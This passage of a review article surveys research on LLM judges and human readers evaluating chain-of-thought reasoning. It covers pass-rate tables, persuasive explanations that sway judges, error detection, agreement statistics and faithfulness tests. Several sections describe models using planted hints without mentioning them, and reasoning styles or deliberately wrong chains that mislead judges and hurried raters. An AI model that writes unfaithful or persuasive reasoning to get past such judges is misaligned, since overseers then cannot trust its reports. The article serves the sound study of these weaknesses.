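They tried three versions at both the start and the end of the reasoning: the true paragraph, the one with a single false fact, and a final one, labeled "False" in the table, in which every fact was meant to be false. The table shows how many answers each judge passed.

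| Judge | Answer alone | Original reasoning | True paragraph at start | True paragraph at end | False paragraph at start | False paragraph at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
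| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, the true but irrelevant paragraph at the start cancelled the whole effect of the reasoning, lowering the pass rate from 91.0% back to 61.0%. Making the facts false cut another 13 points. The judge therefore responded more to the break in the flow than to the falsehoods. Llama3-8B hardly responded to either.

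The paragraph nearly always did more damage at the start than at the end. Tu and colleagues compare this to a person who sees an early mistake and dismisses everything after it.

Adding false facts did not always make GPT-4o reject more answers. It passed 18.4% of answers that began with the true paragraph, 13.4% with one false fact and 7.8% with the third set of changes, but 23.4% with the supposedly all-false version. The published text of that last version still correctly calls the Pacific the largest ocean, so it contains fewer falsehoods than the version before it.

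The drop in pass rates shows, as Tu and colleagues conclude, that judges can spot problems in reasoning if the problems are obvious enough. But these problems had nothing to do with the answers, which were as likely to be right as before. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed just 1% of answers with the true paragraph at the start, so it must have rejected at least 98% of the right ones. A judge that reacts to an irrelevant fact about skeletons may still miss a made-up claim about a music video, which is much harder to check from general knowledge.

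### Newer judges and judges that reason first

All ten judges date from 2025 or earlier, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the judges had to answer without reasoning first. An experiment from October 2026 addresses both limits, though with questions about images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges saw medical scans, charts and other pictures, each with a question and a proposed answer. The 180 answers, 84 right and 96 wrong, stayed the same while the accompanying text varied.

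| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Chain of thought | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |
| Generic filler | 74.9% | 54.5% |
| Chain of thought from another question | 46.0% | 25.5% |

On average, the judges became more willing to accept answers, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) showed no clear change. A developer could easily miss this shift because overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. The judges accepted more wrong answers, but also nearly enough additional right ones to offset them.

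An ordinary explanation persuaded judges as effectively as an argument written to persuade, but only if it supported the answer. Filler that sounded like analysis but mentioned nothing specific made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and reasoning taken from another question made them reject most answers. Irrelevant text also counted against an answer in the experiment on inserted paragraphs.

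Even when judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" on its own, they accepted it 36–39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when it came with filler. Knowing the correct answer reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. On a separate set of easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer themselves, persuasive explanations still raised their acceptance of wrong answers from 16% to 23%.

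Two of the newest judges were harder to persuade. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts hardly changed with explanations of any kind. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones when it saw an ordinary explanation, which raised its d′ by 0.50. Developers hope for this kind of improvement, but Luna's d′ also rose by 0.29 with the filler, which contained nothing that could help it judge the answers. On a second set of images, Luna too accepted more wrong answers when it saw explanations.

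Cai and colleagues also had the judges reason before giving a verdict, and separately changed the rating scale. In each test, explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers, by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main experiment. Judges told to work out their own answer first rejected more wrong answers on average, but the benefit varied by model.

More extensive reasoning might still make a large difference. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended thinking. With reasoning switched off, as in the main experiment, it answered only 59% of them correctly. Some decline was likely, because the researchers had selected questions it got right the first time, but a 41-point drop suggests that they tested many of the judges well below their best.

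Earlier evidence on judges that reason first is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges both when they explained themselves before giving a verdict and when they had to answer immediately. Most were less consistent without the explanation, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved on difficult comparisons. This measures only how consistent a judge's verdicts are, and consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

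Some of the newest models are clearly good at checking reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight judges look for errors in 237 solutions to very hard physics questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the solutions, and no errors were planted. Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. Qwen3-32B flagged 68% of the flawed ones but also 62% of the sound ones, which is barely better than chance. All the judges saw the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it helped them judge the answers.

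AI agents carry out tasks such as booking a hotel online. According to *Gaming the Judge* (2026), the style of an agent's reasoning can also raise a judge's estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

### Should a judge of answers see the reasoning?

If the judge only has to decide whether the final answer is right, there is a good case for hiding the reasoning, since an answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. A judge that reads the lucky chain about the $80 shirt may notice the two mistakes and reject the correct total of $66. Tu and colleagues point out that developers usually train reasoning models to reach correct answers without checking the steps, so correct answers with flawed reasoning are to be expected. Hiding the reasoning also makes comparisons between models fairer, because a model with persuasive reasoning would otherwise look more accurate than it is.

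The case for showing the reasoning is that a judge that sees only the answer must already know the correct one or solve the problem itself. Checking steps can be easier than finding them, just as multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. A raw trace may also mention the correct answer even when its final answer is wrong. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B concluded that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958 but noted that some sources might say 1957, the correct year.

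The physics solutions give an idea of how much a judge could gain by finding errors in the reasoning. In Yeadon and colleagues' sample, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error in the reasoning. A judge that found every error, and rejected any answer whose reasoning contained one, would have accepted none of the wrong answers and 84% of the right ones. It could accept more of the right ones by ignoring harmless errors, because the mistake undermined the argument for the answer in only 2 of the 24 cases.

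No current judge comes close to finding every error, so the benefit depends on how well the judge can evaluate the reasoning. Tu and colleagues doubt that a model can do this reliably if it can't tell whether the answer is right. That may be too pessimistic for mathematics, where a judge can check each step separately. But Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions too, and that on the hardest problems, checking improved only once the checker's own problem-solving ability passed a threshold.

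Whether reasoning helps a judge also depends on the kind of question. A model can't work out the name of a woman in a music video step by step. It has to recall the name, and its "reasoning" mostly consists of other claims recalled from memory, which may also be wrong. A judge that can't recall the name can't check those claims either. This may be why the reasoning helped so little on Natural Questions, and it is a reason to hide reasoning from judges of factual answers unless they can look things up.

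Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by giving the judge a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that this helped on questions with a single correct answer, and that across three judges with very different prices, what a judge was shown mattered more than which judge it was. But the reference answer has to be right. When Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong answers and told the judges that those answers were known to be correct, Fable 5 flagged only 19% of the solutions, compared with 83% when it had no reference answer. The researchers also checked 99 reference answers from the original exam and found that 16 were wrong or physically unsound.

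Without a reliable reference answer, a developer can ask the judge for a verdict on the answer alone, then for a second verdict with the reasoning included. On a sample of answers whose correctness is known, the changes between the two verdicts show whether the reasoning helps that judge. It helps if the judge switches to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones more often than the reverse, by a larger margin than random switching would produce. Qwen3-8B would have failed this test on Natural Questions.

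## Do people and LLM judges miss the same errors?

Developers who replace human raters with an LLM judge usually justify it by showing that the judge agrees with people. This is good evidence only if the people are right, because people and judges that miss the same errors will agree and both be wrong. A developer could catch more errors by using both if they miss different ones, although they would then agree less often.

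### The same flawed reasoning, shown to people and models

Park and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used 400 social situations, each with a picture, a short description and a label for whether annotators considered it morally acceptable. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote step-by-step reasoning about them. The researchers left some chains unchanged and inserted one error in each of the others.

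To see how the errors work, imagine a picture of a man in a priority seat on a bus, with a woman on crutches standing beside him. A clean chain might say that the seat is for people who have trouble standing, that the woman has trouble standing, that the man shows no sign of it, and that he is therefore wrong to keep the seat. The planted errors would look like this:

- **Omission:** the chain leaves out the step about the man's own condition.
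- **Contradiction:** one step says the woman is standing, and a later one says she has a seat.
- **Invented detail:** the chain adds that the man is laughing at her, which neither the picture nor the description supports.

Each of 800 people read one chain with its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

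| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People reported errors in about two thirds of the chains with a contradiction or an invented detail, but in four in ten of those with an omission. Sensitivity (d′), which accounts for false alarms on clean chains, was 0.75 for omissions, 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for invented details.

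Park and colleagues then gave the task to six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models. The models caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. Omissions were the hardest for them too, probably for the same reason. A reader can notice a missing step only by thinking of it, whereas contradictions and invented details appear in the text.

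People and models have trouble with the same kind of error, but they don't necessarily miss the same chains. If people miss 60% of omissions and a model also misses 60%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Park and colleagues compare rates for each kind of error, and only one person saw each combination of chain and verdict, so their results can't narrow that range.

### The verdict mattered more than the steps

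Half of the verdicts matched the annotators' label and half went against it. This made a large difference to how people read the reasoning.

| Reasoning | Error reported, verdict matches label | Error reported, verdict against label | Trust, verdict matches label | Trust, verdict against label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
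| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

When the verdict went against the label, people reported more errors in every kind of chain, including the clean ones. They did not become better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. If anything they became worse, with d′ falling from 1.25 to 0.56 for omissions, from 1.88 to 1.53 for contradictions and from 1.78 to 1.39 for invented details. (With about 100 people in each cell, only the fall for omissions is as large as two standard errors.)

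Even a careful reader might do this. Good reasoning seldom leads to a wrong verdict, so someone who is sure the verdict is wrong has some reason to suspect the steps. Others may have counted the verdict itself as the error.

Trust followed the verdict even more closely. People trusted the system more when its reasoning contained an invented detail but its verdict matched the label (3.02) than when its reasoning was clean but its verdict didn't match (1.97). Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement, as mentioned earlier, and −0.45 with reporting an error. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects whether the reader accepts the verdict. The design probably strengthened this link, because people were asked about trusting similar judgments in future after seeing only one, and those who disagreed with it had little reason to trust the next.

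People who noticed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for chains without a planted error. Noticing the error may have lowered people's trust, but people who disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for a mistake. Park and colleagues make no causal claim. People also answered the error question before rating their trust, so those who had just reported an error may have felt bound to give a low rating.

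The most serious cases are when a reader misses the error and also gives a high rating for agreement or trust (5 or more out of 7). This happened with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of invented details. An appendix to the paper gives higher figures for omissions, 42% or 35% depending on the verdict, but the rate for omissions is well above the other two whichever figure is used.

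### Did a confident tone hide the errors?

The researchers also changed a few words in each chain to vary its tone, using words such as "might" and "possibly" in hedged chains and phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" in confident ones. People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the percentages seem to include the clean chains, because they average 46%, close to the 47.6% for all four kinds of reasoning together and well below the 58.2% for the three flawed kinds. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. The gap between confident and neutral chains is also only about one and a half standard errors in the raw figures, although it is statistically significant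 in a regression that accounts for differences between the situations. Most worryingly, the effect was strongest for omissions, which people were already missing most often.

### When is a missing step an error?

The number of omissions an LLM judge catches depends heavily on its instructions. Park and colleagues tried three prompts. The generic one used the question people had answered, the second added definitions of the three kinds of error, and the third also included an instruction to check for missing premises. The d′ values here are calculated from the published rates.

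| Prompt | Clean chains flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | d′ for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 |

The definitions made the judge much better at recognizing omissions, without causing more false alarms. The prompt telling it to look for missing premises mostly made it more likely to report them, whether or not any were missing. In a batch of 900 clean chains and 100 with an omission, that prompt would catch 11 more omissions than the definitions would, but it would also flag 270 more clean chains.

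With the generic question, people were probably better than the judge at spotting omissions (d′ of 0.75 versus 0.35) and about as good at spotting contradictions. Park and colleagues didn't test whether the definitions would help people as much as they helped the judge. They also give conflicting accounts of which prompt the six models received, so the 30–68% range for omissions could come from either the generic question or the definitions.

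Asking an LLM judge again does not help much. In a test with five separate runs per chain, the average run caught 28.4% of omissions. If the misses had been random, the five runs together would have caught about 81% of the omissions, but they caught only 42%, because the judge missed many of the same ones every time.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable shortcuts. All ordinary reasoning leaves things out, and logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Most people who read the bus example without the step about the man would supply it themselves. The omission is harmless if the man is plainly fit, but readers may supply the premise without checking whether it is true. If he has an artificial leg, the missing step would have shown that the verdict was wrong.

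Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have found the missing steps too obvious to mention. Most disagreements between the two annotators who checked the clean chains were about borderline omissions, as were most of those between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

LLM judges can also fill in gaps. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) describe a proof that left out part of a case analysis. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, made up the missing justification and accepted the proof. One of the prompts found in their prompt search makes use of this tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

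Park and colleagues report that omissions are also the most common error in chains that models write unaided, but the count is uncertain because it relies on labels from GPT-5.2. In a later check, GPT-5.2 labelled 19–26% of its own chains as having an error, depending on how the researchers had asked for the reasoning. The labelling prompt also flags 20% of clean chains, so many of those errors could be false alarms.

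### Finding the first wrong step in mathematics

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step is wrong, so researchers can test judges on mathematical reasoning one step at a time. The standard test used to be ProcessBench, from 2024. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, a judge reads a model's solution and either identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. The judge's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so it is low if either accuracy is low.

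*Hard2Verify* is a harder version, with 200 solutions to recent competition problems. A specialized checking model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on it. Many weaker judges accepted almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, and its published results imply that it passed about 98% of sound solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of flawed ones. GPT-5, the best judge tested, scored 69.7 for naming the first wrong step and 89.5 for judging only whether a solution contained any error, so it often detected that a solution was flawed without locating the first error.

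Finding the first error is hard partly because the judge has to be right about every step before it. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of chains. A judge with 94.1% accuracy per step would get three steps in a row right about 83% of the time.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 888 university-level proofs that experts had marked. The second-to-last column counts a rejection only if the judge's reasons also matched the experts'. The d′ values are calculated from the first two columns of numbers.

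| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 1.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 1.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 1.49 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have nearly the same d′, although GPT-5.5 has a much higher harmonic mean (76.0 versus 54.4). Claude accepted 62% of the invalid proofs because it accepted nearly everything, while GPT-5.5 caught more of them but also rejected a fifth of the valid ones. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and found that it had been too strict with 94 of them, often by treating conventional omissions or harmless notation as errors. As with the moral reasoning, a judge that objects to every gap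 will reject a lot of good work.

The prompt can also shift this threshold. Naik and colleagues found that one strict, step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's average accuracy on valid and invalid olympiad proofs by 27 points because it made the model reject correct proofs.

Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that were hard to judge, using ones on which another model had given inconsistent verdicts. The rates would be better on ordinary proofs, and stronger models have come out since.

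Benchmarks like these can't show whether people miss the same errors as LLM judges, because they treat human experts' marks as correct. The experts who marked the *Hard2Verify* solutions spent more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. An ordinary reader would spend a few minutes and presumably miss much more. A fairer comparison would have people mark the same steps under an ordinary time limit.

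### How closely do LLM ratings match human ratings?

Several studies had people and LLM judges rate the same reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) gave them the easiest task: they only recorded whether a model was trying to solve a problem or arguing that it had no solution. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), they marked each trace as pass or fail on four criteria, such as whether the answer followed from the reasoning. In *GTBench* (2026), they assessed errors in graph theory proofs.

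Other studies asked for scores. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) covered general reasoning quality, and *SpatialChain* (2026) covered reasoning about where things are in a picture. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had law students and LLM judges score how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had analyzed human rights cases.

In the table, ρ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

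| What raters did | Source | Between people | Between LLM and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described what a trace does | *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | κ = 0.96 | κ = 0.94 |
| Passed or failed a trace | *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* | – | κ = 0.78 |
| Assessed errors in proofs | *GTBench* | κ = 0.52–0.57 | κ = 0.48–0.64 |
| Scored general reasoning | *Filtered Reasoning Score* | – | ρ = 0.73 |
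| Scored spatial reasoning | *SpatialChain* | ρ = 0.44 | ρ = 0.49 |
| Scored legal reasoning | Raina and colleagues | α = 0.09 | ρ = 0.16–0.33 |

Agreement is nearly perfect when raters only describe a trace and mostly lower when they have to evaluate it. In two of the studies, the LLM judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but this is weak support for the judge where people agree only moderately.

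The legal study shows how hard such figures can be to interpret. Its three LLM judges agreed with each other far more (α = 0.41) than the three students did, but their scores matched the students' average scores only weakly. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. They attribute the students' low α partly to nearly all their scores being near the top of the scale, where chance agreement is high; 87% of the scores were within a point of each other.

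The same problem weakens the case against the LLM judges. If three people's scores agree so little, their average is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with it at only about 0.5. Compared with that ceiling, GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is respectable.

Merging several people's ratings into one label can also make an LLM judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested this on summaries of computer code and found that merged labels often made LLM judges appear to match or surpass people when the people disagreed among themselves.

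Some disagreements arise because the raters looked at different things. The judge in *SpatialChain* marked down chains that reached the right answer without using the spatial relations listed for the question, while people who checked the same chains only against the picture found them reasonable. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated the coherence of moral reasoning that either kept to one ethical framework or switched between several. Their average ratings for the three types were almost identical (81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 out of 100), although consistency was the first criterion on their form. On a smaller set of 36 items, an LLM gave the consistent reasoning 92.0 and the other two types 64.7 and 60.4. The people may have rated their overall impression while the LLM applied the consistency criterion.

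Raters can also agree that something is wrong without agreeing on what. On one topic in *GTBench*, experts mostly flagged invented claims, while the judge mostly flagged the use of a wrong algorithm, possibly because the judge had missed subtle errors in definitions. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports the same pattern among native speakers of eleven languages and several models, who examined 179 traces. In the proof results, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections were also for the wrong reason.

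An LLM judge tested on human writing may do worse on text written by models. In *BenGER* (2026), which covers German legal problems, the correlation between human and LLM grades for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 on solutions written by people to 0.62 on solutions written by LLMs.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong chains

High agreement would still not show that the raters catch errors. Suppose a person and an LLM judge assess 100 chains, of which 70 are sound and 30 are flawed. Both accept all 70 sound chains and the same 20 flawed ones. They agree on every chain, so their kappa is 1, but each has missed two thirds of the flawed chains.

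Now suppose the judge still accepts all the sound chains and 20 flawed ones, but the 10 flawed chains it rejects are not the 10 that the person rejects.

| | Both catch the same flaws | They catch different flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100% | 80% |
| Kappa | 1 | −0.11 |
| Flaws caught by each | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Flaws caught by at least one | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Kappa is below zero because the judge and the person agree less than 82% of the time, which is how often two raters would agree if each accepted 90% of chains at random. A developer who wants to replace the person would discard this judge, but one who wants to catch errors and can afford to use both should much prefer it.

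The same problem appears in milder form in real data. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, the judge and the annotators agreed on 93% of marks, mostly because both passed most traces. Averaged over the four criteria, the annotators failed about 98 of the 500 traces, and the judge passed about 20 of those, or a fifth. On whether a trace cited the right documents, the judge passed 29% of the traces the annotators had failed. These counts exclude flaws that both the judge and the annotators missed, which no comparison between raters can reveal. In a test reported in *DecepChain*, hurried human raters and an LLM judge both trusted deliberately wrong chains about as often as ordinary ones.

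It is still unclear how much people's errors overlap with models' when judging reasoning, but there is evidence from other tasks. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) had people and four models look for fakes among 999 images. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images as each other, with correlations of 0.66–0.84, but people's correlation with any one model was only 0.26–0.34. Part of that difference may be because individual people are less consistent, which lowers their correlation with any other judge.

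Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges that choose the better of two responses. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much independent evidence as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

judges. One panel of ten judges, made by giving each of five open models two different prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Frontier and open models shared far fewer errors with each other (a correlation of 0.07).

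These results suggest that a person may add more to an LLM judge than a second, similar judge would, but getting that benefit is harder. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks that models had also done. People and models made different enough mistakes that combining their judgments could have improved accuracy considerably, but the methods tested added little on average to the better of the two. One difficulty is knowing who is right when they disagree. Rejecting every chain that either rater rejects worked in the example only because neither rejected any sound chains. In practice, their false alarms would add up too. When the researchers gave people AI assistance instead, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose.

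### What agreement with people can validate

Agreement with people shows that a judge can stand in for those people, reading that kind of text under those conditions. That is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to predict how convincing customers will find an explanation needs a judge that misses the errors customers miss, so a judge that caught every error would be a poor guide. Agreement is also good evidence that the judge is right when any attentive reader could answer the question correctly, such as whether a trace tries to solve the problem.

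If the judge is supposed to assess validity, the developer has to show that the human raters can find errors. The developer can mix in chains with known errors and report results for those chains separately. In the example with 100 chains, the developer would then report a detection rate of 10 out of 30 alongside the perfect kappa. The developer can also use raters with enough expertise and time, like the mathematicians who marked *Hard2Verify*. Agreement with them is evidence that a judge can check competition mathematics, but little evidence of how it would do on legal or moral reasoning.

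Even careful checking may not catch every omission. The two annotators who checked Park and colleagues' clean chains agreed closely, which shows that they mostly noticed the same things. But if both filled in a missing step without realizing it, as many readers do, the chain would still count as clean, and the study would count a participant's correct report of the gap as a false alarm.

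## Does convincing reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A reader can treat a chain of thought as an argument for the answer and check whether the steps hold up, or treat it as a record of how the model reached the answer. The hinted chain about the $80 shirt is a good argument for $66, but it is a false record because the model took that answer from a friend's remark.

A reader who finds every step sound still can't tell whether the model did the calculation as written, recalled a similar one, or chose the answer first and then wrote steps to fit it.

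A sound argument justifies trust in this particular answer, wherever the steps came from, just as a proof copied from a textbook is still a proof. Trust in the model also concerns what it will do next time, and a chain of thought supports that trust only if it faithfully records how the model reached its answer. The customer can safely pay the $66, but she would be wrong to conclude that the model would have corrected the friend if he had said $70.

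### Which steps did the model depend on?

A reader who treats a chain as a record will usually form a view of which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether such views are right. They took chains that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school arithmetic problems and split them into sentences. Then they removed one sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write a later "target" sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the removed one had influenced it. In symbols, step *c* influences step *t* if

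M(question, steps 1 to *t* − 1) ≠ M(question, steps 1 to *t* − 1 without *c*)

where M is the next sentence the model writes and ≠ means "differs in meaning from". The models always chose the most probable next token, so chance played no part. The researchers never removed the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written it again. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale, and the researchers discarded the borderline pairs.

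They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the chain of thought up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without the sentence that influenced it.

In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably pick the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the original problem.

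The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, got 29.0% right on average, when guessing would give 25%. The best scored 48%. Technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but 10 out of 25 is 40%.) Guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

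The averages don't show how much scores differed between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on R1's chains, well above chance, and 20.9% on Qwen's, below chance. Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal, but readers evidently learned something from R1's chains.

Part of the gap may also come from how the test defines influence. If a chain states the reduced price of the shirt twice, removing either statement leaves the other, so neither counts as an influence even if the model needs one of them. The test can also overstate influence. If a model gives one continuation a 51% chance and another 49%, removing almost any sentence could reverse their order, and the test would count that sentence as a full influence.

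A sentence in the chain can also change without changing the answer. In one of R1's chains, the model correctly calculates that 16 glasses cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants traced this question to a step in the price calculation, but it depended on "Okay, let's see", 17 sentences earlier. Without that earlier sentence, R1 would have gone straight on to state the total. A reader who took "Wait" as a sign that R1 had detected a possible error in the arithmetic would have been wrong, although the arithmetic was correct either way.

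The experiment provides no evidence about how well people judge correctness, because both models solved every problem and nobody asked the participants whether the reasoning was sound. Most of them could surely have checked that eight pairs of glasses at $8 a pair cost $64. They did badly at using the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer, but they may still be good at using it as an argument for that answer.

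Levy and colleagues only removed steps. Altering a step would instead test whether the model uses the step's content. A researcher could change the shirt discount from $20 to $22 and let the model continue. If the total changed to $63.80, the model would be using the written number. If it stayed at $66, the model would be getting its answer some other way, or correcting the mistake without writing the correction down.

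### Planting a hint

Researchers can also introduce something that may influence the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint toward a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. If the chain in those cases doesn't mention the hint, it leaves out something that changed the answer.

Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues made this method well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question and wrote plausible reasons without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. These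 models also often used hints without mentioning them.

The measured rate at which chains of thought mention a hint depends on which answers researchers count. Suppose a model chooses option B in 10 of 100 answers without a hint and in 40 of 100 with a hint toward B. The hint probably changed about 30 answers. If 12 of the 40 chains that end in B mention the hint, the rate is 30% of all B answers but 40% of the answers the hint changed. The second figure is fairer because the model would have chosen B in the other ten cases anyway, so it had less reason to mention the hint.

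When a model doesn't mention a hint, its chain of thought is incomplete, but the steps it wrote may still have affected its answer. The model might get the idea of $66 from the friend and then check it by doing the sum. A high rate of mentions doesn't show that chains are faithful in general, because a planted hint tests only the influence the researcher thought of.

These experiments also need the raw trace, because a summary may omit a mention of the hint. For current commercial models that withhold the raw trace, the best evidence has to come from the companies or from testers they give access to.

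### Traces that help without making sense

Writing a chain makes models more accurate, which might suggest that they reason in the way the text describes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference. It comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which also ran the exam-problem study. The group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned from the correct paths alone, while others also learned from traces of A-star, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance traveled and estimated distance remaining. Each line of a trace records the algorithm adding a cell to its list or crossing one off, so a program can check every step.

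A third group learned from swapped traces. Each example contained a maze and its correct path, but the trace between them came from a different maze. The table shows the share of new mazes each model solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves made by a random walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
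| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves made by a random walk | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote out a search unrelated to the maze they were given, then gave the right path. They never produced a valid trace, yet they beat the models trained on correct traces in nine of the ten tests. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces help because their format is consistent, not because their content is correct.

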